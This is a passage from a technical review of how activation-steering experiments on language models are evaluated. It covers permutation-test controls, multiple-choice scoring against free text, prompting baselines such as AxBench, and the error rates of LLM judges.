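Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per family. With that number, even a direction that beat all 300 controls would have had an adjusted p-value of 3/101, or about .030, so no result could have passed at .01. Getting below .01 takes at least 300 draws per family. The correction is stricter than necessary, because requiring the direction to beat every family already limits false positives. Without the correction, 100 draws per family would have been just enough (1/101 = .0099), provided that no control in any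 family did as well as the direction. The sign-shuffled result would have failed with or without the correction, because Holm's method leaves the largest p-value unchanged.

Fewer draws are enough to estimate an average. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), results varied little across five random controls, but five draws cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

The direction also had to help consistently. Luo and colleagues tested whether the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, −1.5, was better than the controls' effect at the same point. It was not better in any family. Nobody knows how large an improvement this part of the test could have detected, so failing it is weak evidence that the direction lacks specificity.

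### Controls that resemble the target

A quarter of the sign-shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, although shuffling is supposed to remove the concept and keep everything else. This can happen because the shared components don't cancel completely. For example, if there are 100 pairs, each difference might have a component of 3 along a shared direction and a component of 4 in a perpendicular direction of its own. After random sign flips, the shared components average to about 0.3 in one direction or the other, and the individual components average to a vector of length about 0.4. The shuffled vector then has a length of about 0.5, and its cosine with the shared direction is typically 0.6 or −0.6.

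Shuffling did shrink the shared component from 3 to 0.3. But the researchers then scale the vector back up to the same dose, which restores much of it. More pairs don't help, because both components shrink at the same rate. What matters is how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction $u$:

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and rms is the root mean square. In the example $A$ is 0.6. In the experiment it was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577.

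The four shuffled directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so the real direction failed to stand out from near copies of itself. Luo and colleagues still count the result as negative, since the p-value is valid if each pair's sign was equally likely to go either way, but they point out that the test doesn't compare the real direction with concept-free vectors. The subspace controls also overlap with the target. Their spread of 0.338 implies that about 95% of the real direction's length lies within the eight-dimensional subspace, since $0.338 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 0.95$.

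The researchers also plotted the effect of all 960 controls against their cosine with the real direction. The average random direction produced 26.5% of the real effect, a share that a researcher would have attributed to the concept if they had compared the real direction only with no intervention. Controls with a cosine of about 0.30 produced 73%, and those at 0.49 produced 85%. The reverse of the real direction moved the preference by −3.90. The effect therefore depends on direction and is much more than general disturbance, but a wide range of directions produces most of it. The plot combines three families of controls that differ in more than their cosines, and it covers one behavior at one layer of one model.

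Something other than sycophancy may also explain the direction's effect, because in the examples used to build it, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Luo and colleagues tested for a related problem with 64 facts, each paired once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Across all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as expected of a direction that makes the model oppose its user. In the fourth, the score improved, but the number of correct answers when the user was wrong fell from 51 to 50.

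### Can any direction pass?

To check that a steering vector could pass the test, Luo and colleagues ran it on behaviors where they expected steering to work, using 512 test items and 999 draws per family. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

These successes don't fully carry over to the sycophancy experiment, because its shuffling gave every block of 16 pairs exactly eight positive and eight negative signs. In the example with 100 pairs, balanced signs would cancel the shared component completely, so balanced shuffling probably leaves less of the target in the controls and makes them easier to beat. None of the passes held up under a conservative allowance for slightly unequal odds of the two signs (a sensitivity parameter of 1.10, where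 1 means equal odds).

### Three studies with other controls

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used simpler controls and found a clear difference. They steered Qwen2-7B along the weights of a probe for correct answers, on 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. As the steering strength rose from −5 to +5, the error rate fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.52, a swing of 9.1 points, or about 56 questions. The swing was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for the same random direction with its component along the probe removed. A random direction has hardly any such component, so the two controls are almost the same vector, and the half-point difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise. In five other models, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

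This is good evidence that the effect does not come from general disturbance, at least when the vectors have equal length. It is weaker evidence that the vector controls correctness, because the study did not compare it with directions for other concepts. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of only 0.66 on three other datasets. The vector may control something narrower, such as resistance to popular misconceptions.

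Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, designed a more varied set of controls. They gave 11 models hospital discharge notes and asked which of 17 disease categories the main diagnosis belonged to. They then added a direction for the correct category, built from sparse autoencoder features, and measured the probability of the correct answer letter. Each of their four controls targets one alternative explanation:

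- *Shuffled labels*: the procedure for finding directions improves answers even without real categories.
- *Wrong category*: any clinical direction helps.
- *Random directions*: any push of this size helps.
- *Output weights for the correct letter*: the direction just promotes that letter.

In the five Qwen-based models, steering raised the probability by 4 to 8 percentage points, and 3 to 9 points remained after the researchers subtracted the average effect of three or four random directions. The category directions were almost perpendicular to the letters' output weights, and adding those weights didn't reproduce the effect. When three models wrote free-text diagnoses, the correct direction gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. Random directions didn't help, and wrong-category directions made the diagnoses worse.

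The Gemma results are much weaker, and subtracting the random-direction effect makes some of them look better than they are. In Gemma-3-4B, steering raised the probability by 0.6 points while random directions lowered it by 3.5, so most of the reported 4.1-point "chapter-specific" effect comes from the drop under random directions. Two of the six Gemma models had confidence intervals that included zero, and in one other model the specific effect was slightly negative. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best for the category direction and ran the controls at those settings, which favors the category direction even on held-out notes.

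The paper describes an inverted-U dose-response in every model, but in seven of the 11, the best strength was the largest one tested, so any decline at the chosen layers would have to occur at higher strengths. The prompt also lists most category names beside the wrong diagnosis codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases with the codes for respiratory diseases. This may have lowered the models' unsteered accuracy.

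*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports an inconclusive steering test. Zolfaghari trained "honest" and "dishonest" versions of five models on correct and incorrect answers. A probe separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then steered the honest version toward dishonesty with pushes one and two times as long as the typical activation, using 60 questions per strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of incorrect answers rose from 53% to 80% with a push toward dishonesty, but it also rose to 78% with an equal push toward honesty. Most of the steered Llama text that Zolfaghari inspected was meaningless repetition, which the automatic scoring still counted as correct or incorrect. The error rate changed irregularly with strength in every model, and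 Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion. Testing much smaller pushes, and pushes of the same size in random directions, would have made the experiment more informative.

### Prompting as a practical baseline

A team that wants a behavior can also ask for it in a prompt. A prompt doesn't control for specificity, since it changes many activations at once. But a vector may work through exactly the right concept and still be less useful than a sentence of instructions.

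The main comparison comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and tried to make two Gemma-2 models include each concept in their answers to unrelated instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 2, with low marks for answers that lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or weren't fluent. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

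| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering, which agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 was small in the 2-billion-parameter model and large in the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored about 1.07. That score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompts on the larger model and got 1.079.

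The scores of the other methods depend heavily on tuning. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the smaller model, compared with about 0.64 in the original study and 0.70–0.73 for the original prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoder features close to the original LoRA score by labeling them with real forum tags and choosing a strength for each feature. However, they used different concepts, and prompting also scored higher on those. They call the comparison with prompting arguably unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage".

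Prompting no longer beats every form of steering on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, and trains a small model to imitate it with a single direction. This form of steering compares favorably with prompting on the benchmark's concepts. Prompting is still better on IFEval, a test of more complex instructions, because one direction can't represent everything the instructions require.

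## Multiple-choice scores and free text can disagree

Many of the control comparisons, including SteerCheck, measured changes in a model's preference between fixed answers. This format is popular because the score is exact and takes a single run of the model. But people mostly use language models to write text, and a vector that changes which answer a model picks may not change what it writes.

### How researchers score a choice

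A multiple-choice prompt lists the options and stops just before the answer. Researchers read off the probability of each option and compute a log-likelihood margin:

$$m = \log P(\text{target option}) - \log P(\text{other option}).$$

The steering effect is the margin with steering minus the margin without it. If steering raises the target letter from 20% to 40% and lowers the other letter from 60% to 40%, the margin rises from −1.10 to 0, so the effect is 1.10. Braun measured steering effects this way. When the options are longer than one token, researchers often average the log-probability over each option's tokens.

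A direction built from multiple-choice prompts can encode the answer letters as well as the concept. Suppose C always stands for "expected" and A for "taboo". The model's activation just before it answers may represent both the judgment and the letter it is about to write, in which case the mean difference contains both. Either can then raise the score on a test that uses the same letters. Many datasets therefore put the target answer under A half the time and under B the other half, but this may not be enough. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traced much of the unreliability of steering vectors to biases involving particular answer tokens and positions, which simple changes to the training data didn't remove.

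### Reassigning the letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* introduced Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation in August 2026 to separate steering's effect on which letter a model chooses from its effect on which meaning the model chooses. The researchers build a direction, fix its layer and strength, and then change only what the letters stand for.

The researchers' main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviors in context. Cooking food on a boat, for instance, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They built the directions from prompts that listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C, with one direction for each pair of labels, such as from taboo to expected. They then tested the directions, without changing them, on every other assignment of labels to letters. When B means "expected" and C means "taboo", the taboo-to-expected direction should favor B over C if it controls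 the judgment, but C over A if it controls the letter.

The table gives averages over three pairs of labels and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
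| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original letter assignment, the two effects are equal by definition, so testing with those letters cannot distinguish them. In the second row, steering still favors the old letters by 3.07 but moves the model away from the intended label.

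The directions could still have carried some of the labels' meaning despite the −0.97. Suppose steering adds $L$ to the margin between the old letters and $S$ to the margin between the labels, in each case half by raising the target and half by lowering the other. The original gain is then $L + S$. In the second row, "expected" has moved to B, which the letter part of the taboo-to-expected direction doesn't affect, and "taboo" has moved to C, which that part raises by $L/2$. The effect on the labels is therefore $S - L/2$, and the effect on the old letters is similarly $L - S/2$. With $L = 3.6$ and $S = 1.0$, the predicted original gain is 4.6, and the predicted second-row effects are −0.8 on the labels and 3.1 on the old letters, all close to the observed values. For the last three rows, the predicted average effects are 3.6 on the letters and 1.0 on the labels, and the observed averages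 are 3.6 and 0.9. By this estimate, roughly three quarters of the original gain came from the letters, though individual rows differ considerably from the predictions.

The new labels may simply have confused the models. Without steering, they classified only 47–51% of cases correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. But the letters also came out ahead on the 309 pairs that models classified correctly under all six assignments.

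The researchers also shuffled the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect followed the letters more than their original rows. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 3.36 with A, B, C to 0.28 with X, Y, Z. In Qwen2.5-7B, unlike the other three models, steering followed the labels more than the letters.

### The part of the direction that acts on letters

To find the source of the letter effect, the researchers computed how the activation would have to change to make one letter more likely than another. Across many prompts, most of these changes lay in a subspace of only 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. The part of the steering direction inside this subspace had 15.4% of the direction's squared norm but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The rest of the direction kept 1.0% of the effect.

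The 96.3% is less surprising given that the researchers chose the subspace to contain the directions to which the letters' scores are sensitive. A small push changes those scores only through the part of it that lies along those directions. The rest of the vector gives more informative evidence. It did almost nothing to promote the intended labels either, even after the researchers scaled it up to full length, so the letter component wasn't hiding a strong effect on the judgment.

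The researchers also built the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the question or the letters appeared. The effect on the old letters nearly disappeared, but the effect on the labels remained close to zero.

Averaging directions built under all six assignments worked better. This balanced direction had a smaller effect under the original letters (1.26, down from 4.62) but a larger one when the model answered with the label words (3.91, up from 2.85). The letters still outweighed the labels only in Mistral, and only slightly. However, the balanced direction made the models no better at ranking contexts, such as placing the chef above the engineer, because adding the same vector everywhere pushes both toward "expected".

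### Where the result reverses

On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning more than the letters under all five reassignments. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, steering followed the letters more in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, while in Qwen it followed the meaning more every time.

The reversal on Social Chemistry 101 may be due to the choice of layer rather than the dataset. In three of the four models, the researchers steered at an earlier layer on Social Chemistry 101 than on NormBank. Halfway through the network on NormBank, the labels gained about twice as much as the old letters, and the letters gained more only in later layers. Running both datasets at the same layers would show which factor matters. A researcher can't tell whether a gain belongs to the letters without reassigning them.

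### The same vectors in free text

The paper then examines vectors that other researchers had published for three behaviors in Llama-2 chat models. These vectors were built for contrastive activation addition, which steers a model with a mean-difference direction from paired examples. A panel of language models rated 918 free-text responses from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the relevant behavior. The panel's scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

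| Behavior | Model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The sizes of the effects on the two scales aren't comparable, and the free-text test used twice the steering strength, but we can still compare which behaviors changed. Refusal looks as steerable as hallucination in multiple choice, but the free text shows no clear increase in refusals. In the smaller model, steering sycophancy had a clear effect on the free text but none on the multiple-choice scores.

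A preference for one letter can't explain the refusal result, because the effects for refusal and hallucination stayed at 94–110% of their original size when the researchers swapped A and B. The refusal vector did make models prefer the refusing answer when both answers were shown. But writing a refusal without seeing one as an option may depend on something else, so swapping the letters can't replace reading what the model writes.

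A larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), found a similar split. Raj used two-option questions to choose layers and strengths for seven behaviors in four models. The gains carried over to new questions of the same kind, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj then tested three of the behaviors in free text, which a language model rated from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
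|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, as it might if the vector were just disturbing the model. With 24 prompts per behavior, small differences are uncertain, but a high correlation between two sets of multiple-choice questions didn't guarantee the same result in free text. Some steered responses also never ended, a failure that can't be seen in a single answer letter, and Raj excluded those cases before rating.

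### When balanced letters hide an effect

Balancing the letters keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a change in judgment. It can also make a powerful intervention appear to have no effect, as Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) found in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They had models play simple two-player games by choosing Option J or Option P, and presented each game in four forms so that each action had each letter equally often. They then steered the models along a direction related to how strongly the payoffs favored an action.

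In an early run, adding vectors between half and twice the length of the activation changed the model's choice in 78–99% of cases, compared with 10–30% for random vectors of the same length. But in every large shift, adding the vector made the model choose J and subtracting it made the model choose P, whatever the letters stood for.

Suppose a model is undecided between two actions labeled J and P, and a vector makes it always answer J. When J is the better action, the vector raises the probability of choosing that action from 50% to 100%. When P is the better action, the vector lowers that probability from 50% to 0%. The average change across the two letter assignments is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector did nothing. Ferraz and colleagues call the vector an "answer-token button" and the result a "fake null". Computing the effect separately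 for each letter assignment reveals the problem.

The early run used a version of the direction that they later corrected, and they didn't repeat the run, so it is evidence about large doses and not about the final direction. For the main experiment, they used vectors 5–25% as long as the activation and first removed the component that separates the letters J and P. At layer 65 of 80, steering still raised the preference for the better action in two Qwen models, in all nine games where each player had one action that was best whatever the other did. At layer 79, removing the letter component eliminated nearly all the effect. The evidence at layer 65 concerns the probabilities of the two options, and the results were inconclusive when the models generated their choices again.

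### Scoring whole answers by likelihood

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a vector meant to make Llama 2 7B Chat accept changes to itself. When asked whether it authorized a more formal tone, with "yes" and "no" as options, the steered model chose "yes". When asked without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. This is only one reply in each format, but it shows that the two formats can disagree.

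They proposed four requirements for evaluating steering:

- The test should resemble open-ended generation.
- It should take into account how confident the model is in its words.
- Its scores should be comparable across behaviors.
- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

The second requirement matters because one sampled text can hide a large change. In another of their examples, a model steered toward short-term rewards still wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, which was to wait. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could easily have said "immediate". Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely words favored the short term.

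Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts per behavior, had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behavior and one that opposed it, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. Scoring the two separately shows whether steering promotes the behavior or only suppresses its opposite. On the quarter of items where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, a method that edits selected attention heads raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by 0.08. The contrastive vector for short-term rewards made both kinds of continuation less likely, by 0.02 and 0.05. The vector for accepting changes lowered the opposing continuations by 0.04 but didn't raise the ones that showed the behavior. They concluded that contrastive steering worked less well than earlier reports had suggested.

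They also found that the sycophancy vector had almost no effect, but they tested it on truthful and false statements, so this result doesn't conflict with the later increase in sycophantic free text. The test is also limited because GPT-4 wrote the continuations. Llama might never produce them itself, so making them more or less likely may not change what it writes.

Answer length can also distort likelihood scores. *Where to Steer* (2026) sums the token log-probabilities in each response and subtracts one total from the other. Suppose the wanted response has 20 tokens and the unwanted one has 10, and steering disturbs the model in a general way that lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1. The totals fall by 2 and 1, so the margin moves by 1 toward the unwanted response. Averaging per token would leave the margin unchanged.

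### Where multiple choice is still useful

Multiple choice measures the target behavior directly if a system's real task is to pick from a list, as in classification. It also provides a check that doesn't depend on another model's ratings. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses it as such a check alongside free text, and averages over three random assignments of the answers to A and B.

Vectors built from multiple-choice questions can also work in free text. In *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), such vectors improved short written answers on ten tests of social bias. Each question had a known correct answer, so the task stayed close to the original multiple-choice questions.

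Researchers can also use multiple choice to develop methods that they then test in free text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ranked layers by $d'$, the measure of separation that Braun used. In multiple choice, steering at the best of the top three layers achieved a median of 97% of the largest possible improvement. In free text, the figure was 90–100%, depending on how the researchers built the direction. They built new directions from written responses for the free-text test, so the result supports the ranking method but does not show that multiple-choice vectors can be reused.

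Another of their methods worked less reliably in free text than on multiple-choice questions. It checks which side of the midpoint an answer's activation falls on along the steering direction. For three of five behaviors, this showed almost perfectly whether the model had picked the target option in multiple-choice questions. In free text, it matched the judged behavior only in some cases, depending on the behavior, the model and how they had built the direction.

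## Using a language model to judge the outputs

Steering experiments produce a lot of free text, which has to be read before it can count as evidence. In SteerCheck's free-text test, Luo and colleagues generated 246,528 responses. An LLM judge labeled all of them, and three people read 1,368. LLM judges make large experiments practical, but they also make mistakes, and steering can change how often they make them.

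### Scores and comparisons

In absolute scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a number or a label. In a paired comparison, it reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that shows more of some property, such as honesty.

Absolute scores can show how strong an effect is, but only if the scale leaves room for differences. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compares its steering method with the best existing one on a personality benchmark. Across six models, every fluency score was 4.99 or 5.00, so the scores can't show whether either method damaged the text. Paired comparisons can pick up smaller differences, but they don't measure how large those differences are. For example, a careful judge could prefer the steered text every time even if steering made each response only very slightly more honest.

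Researchers usually summarize paired comparisons as a win rate, with each tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

If a tie counts as half a win, 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses give a win rate of 60%. A win rate of 50% can come from 50 wins and 50 losses or from 10 wins, 80 ties and 10 losses, so it helps to report ties separately. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues computed win rates from absolute scores, counting the method with the higher score on each concept as the winner. Linear probes had a much lower average score than sparse autoencoder features but still had a win rate of 43% against them. Many ties, probably with both methods scoring zero, would explain this.

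A judge may also favor a response because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 30% of pairs and decides the rest on their merits. If steering has no effect but the steered response always comes first, its win rate is 30% + 35% = 65%. Randomizing the order brings this back to 50%, but the win rate still understates a real effect. If the steered response is better in 80% of pairs, its measured win rate is 15% + 56% = 71%. In order swapping, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is again 71%, but the 30% tie rate measures how often the order decided the result.

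The judge should also be blind, which means that nothing in its prompt identifies the steered response. Blinding is harder when steering leaves visible traces, such as repeated phrases.

The last precaution concerns the confidence interval. Researchers often sample several responses per prompt, and those responses tend to win or lose together. Suppose a steered model wins 60% of 500 comparisons, five for each of 100 prompts. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. If results on the same prompt have a correlation $\rho$ and there are $m$ comparisons per prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

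$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 3, and the interval widens to about 53% to 67%. Researchers can also bootstrap a clustered interval, which doesn't require estimating $\rho$. They repeatedly draw whole prompts at random, with all their comparisons, and recompute the win rate each time.

### AxBench's three scores

A single score for the target concept would reward a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever. In AxBench, the judge therefore gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score $c$ measures how well the response incorporates the concept, the instruction score $i$ how well it relates to the instruction, and the fluency score $f$ how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

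$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A response that is full of the concept and relevant to the instruction, but unreadable, scores (2, 2, 0). Its ordinary average would be 1.33, higher than the 1.00 for a response that scores (1, 1, 1). The harmonic mean gives the unreadable response 0 and the other 1.00. A milder weakness lowers the overall score less, so (2, 2, 1) still gets 1.50.

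The result also depends on whether researchers take the harmonic mean before or after averaging across responses. Suppose half of a method's responses contain the concept but are broken text, scoring (2, 2, 0), and the other half are fluent but lack the concept, scoring (0, 2, 2), so no response succeeds. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) takes the harmonic mean of each response's scores and then averages the results, which would give this method 0. Averaging each of the three scores across responses first gives (1, 2, 1), which has a harmonic mean of 1.20.

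Jafari and colleagues' overall scores match the second calculation. For prompting on Llama-3.2-3B, for example, they report average scores of 0.63, 1.78 and 1.07 and an overall score of 0.97, which is the harmonic mean of those averages. Their overall scores are therefore not comparable with those in AxBench, even though both are calculated from the same three ratings.

The concept score suits concepts that a text can mention, and many of AxBench's concepts are topics or kinds of wording. It suits honesty less well, because a response could discuss honesty at length and score 2 while containing a lie. To measure honesty, the judge would have to be asked a different question, and would often need to be given the correct answer to the prompt.

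### Steered text against steered text

A paired comparison can leave out the unsteered model. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied whether a model's numerical ratings of its own state, such as how happy it is, track directions inside the model. They first had to check that those directions affect what the model writes. They built four directions (sad to happy, bored to interested, distracted to focused, and planning to impulsive) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

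For each of 20 user messages, the model being tested generated one response with the direction added and one with it subtracted. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received the two responses in random order and answered a question such as which one sounds happier. Repeating this at three strengths gave 60 comparisons for each combination of model and direction. The judge picked the response steered toward the quality it was asked about in 63% to 97% of comparisons, with a median of 82%.

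As a control, the judge also compared pairs of unsteered responses, after the researchers had randomly marked one response in each pair as "correct". It picked the marked response in 322 of 640 pairs, or 50.3%. Because the marking is random, even a judge that always chose the first response would score about 50%, so this control can't detect a position bias. It does show how much results from 20 comparisons can vary by chance, since the judge picked the marked response in between 6 and 14 of the 20 pairs for individual combinations.

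The weakest steering result was for focus in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the judge was right in 7, 14 and 17 of 20 comparisons as the strength increased. The total, 38 of 60, is significantly above chance only if the comparisons are independent, but they share 20 messages. The dose-response pattern is better evidence. In an analysis that allowed for differences between messages, accuracy rose with strength in 30 of the 32 combinations, all except impulsivity in a Llama model and in a Qwen model.

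When a judge compares two responses steered in opposite directions, damage common to both can't favor either. But the judge's choice doesn't show which response steering changed. If a model is already as cheerful as it can be, adding the happy direction may do nothing while subtracting it makes the model gloomy. The judge would then pick the "happy" response almost every time, even though adding the direction didn't make the model happier. Comparing each steered response with an unsteered one would show which had changed.

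### When steering changes the judge's errors

Suppose a judge labels responses as honest or dishonest. As in the triage study, its sensitivity is the share of honest responses that it labels honest, and its specificity the share of dishonest ones that it labels dishonest. If the true rate of honesty is $p$, the judge reports

$$p_{\text{judge}} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

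If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a true rate of 30% is measured as 0.27 + 0.14 = 41%, and a true rate of 50% as 0.45 + 0.10 = 55%. A real improvement of 20 percentage points is therefore measured as 14. Constant error rates multiply the true effect by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so they don't produce an effect when there is none.

Now suppose that steering has no effect on honesty but makes the text odd, for instance by adding hedges. The judge might label some hedged falsehoods as honest, so that its specificity on steered text falls to 0.6. The true rate of honest answers is still 30%, but the judge now labels 0.27 + 0.28 = 55% of answers as honest. The researchers see the same rise from 41% to 55% as before, and they can't tell the two cases apart from the judge's labels.

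The judge's errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose steering raises the share of honest answers from 30% to 50%, but the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.9 on unsteered text to 0.62 on steered text. If the judge mislabels 20% of dishonest answers as honest in both cases, the reported rate stays at 41%.

Solving the equation for $p$ corrects the estimate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

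For the odd text, this gives (0.55 − 0.4)/0.5 = 30%, the true rate. Using the specificity measured on unsteered text would give (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50%, a false improvement. Researchers therefore have to compare the judge's ratings with people's separately for steered and unsteered text. In the example, the judge is right about 83% of unsteered responses and 69% of steered ones, but a validation study that mixed them equally would hide this difference in an overall figure of 76%.

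The number of human labels matters too. With 100 dishonest responses from each condition, the fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.6 would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the researchers would probably notice it. With 25 from each, the margin would be 25 points.

A judge's mistakes especially distort the measured rate of rare outcomes. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) used an LLM judge to count how often steered models wrongly refused 350 harmless prompts. Suppose a model wrongly refuses seven of them, or 2%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would correctly label about six of these as refusals, but would also mislabel about 17 of the other 343 answers as refusals. It would report a refusal rate of almost 7%, and nearly three quarters of the refusals it counted would be false positives.

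### How well judges agree with people

A judge that gives the same score every time may still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. The average correlation between pairs of people was 0.967, so ambiguous answers are unlikely to explain the models' low correlations.

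The answers came from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. On average, LLaMA scored them 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen scored them 10 points higher. If these differences were the same for steered and unsteered text, they would cancel out when comparing the two. But a judge that scores poor writing too highly may also miss the damage done by strong steering. Stronger judges may do better. Tiwari's confidence intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat the three answers to each question as independent.

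In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement between model judges and human annotators, at 82%. They steered models toward reasoning strategies such as backtracking, then had three models vote on whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text.

In SteerCheck, the judge, Gemma-3-27B, failed its validation. It had a macro-F1 of .562, below the threshold of .80 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it uses the label) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On whether a response stated the correct fact, the judge scored .405, although the three human raters had agreed on every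 response. For at least one of the main labels, it didn't identify any cases correctly.

| Study | Texts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Pairs of reasoning passages | Share of verdicts matching people's | 0.82 |
| Tiwari | Answers from a very small model | Correlation with average human score | 0.275 and 0.340 |
| Luo and colleagues | Short answers, with and without steering | Macro-F1 against human labels | .562 |

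These results can't be used to rank the judges, because the measures are affected by different things. The percentage of matching verdicts depends on how common each verdict is. If judges and people both said "yes" to 80% of pairs at random, they would agree on 68% of them, so 82% agreement would be a modest improvement over chance. If both said "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance. A correlation doesn't change when a judge scores every text too high by the same amount, but it falls when all the texts are of similar quality.

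Macro-F1 can be low even when a judge gets most labels right. In SteerCheck, people labeled 1,141 of the 1,368 responses as factually correct, 146 as false, 34 as mixed and 47 as unresolved. A judge that called every response correct would match 83% of these labels, but its macro-F1 across the four categories would be .23.

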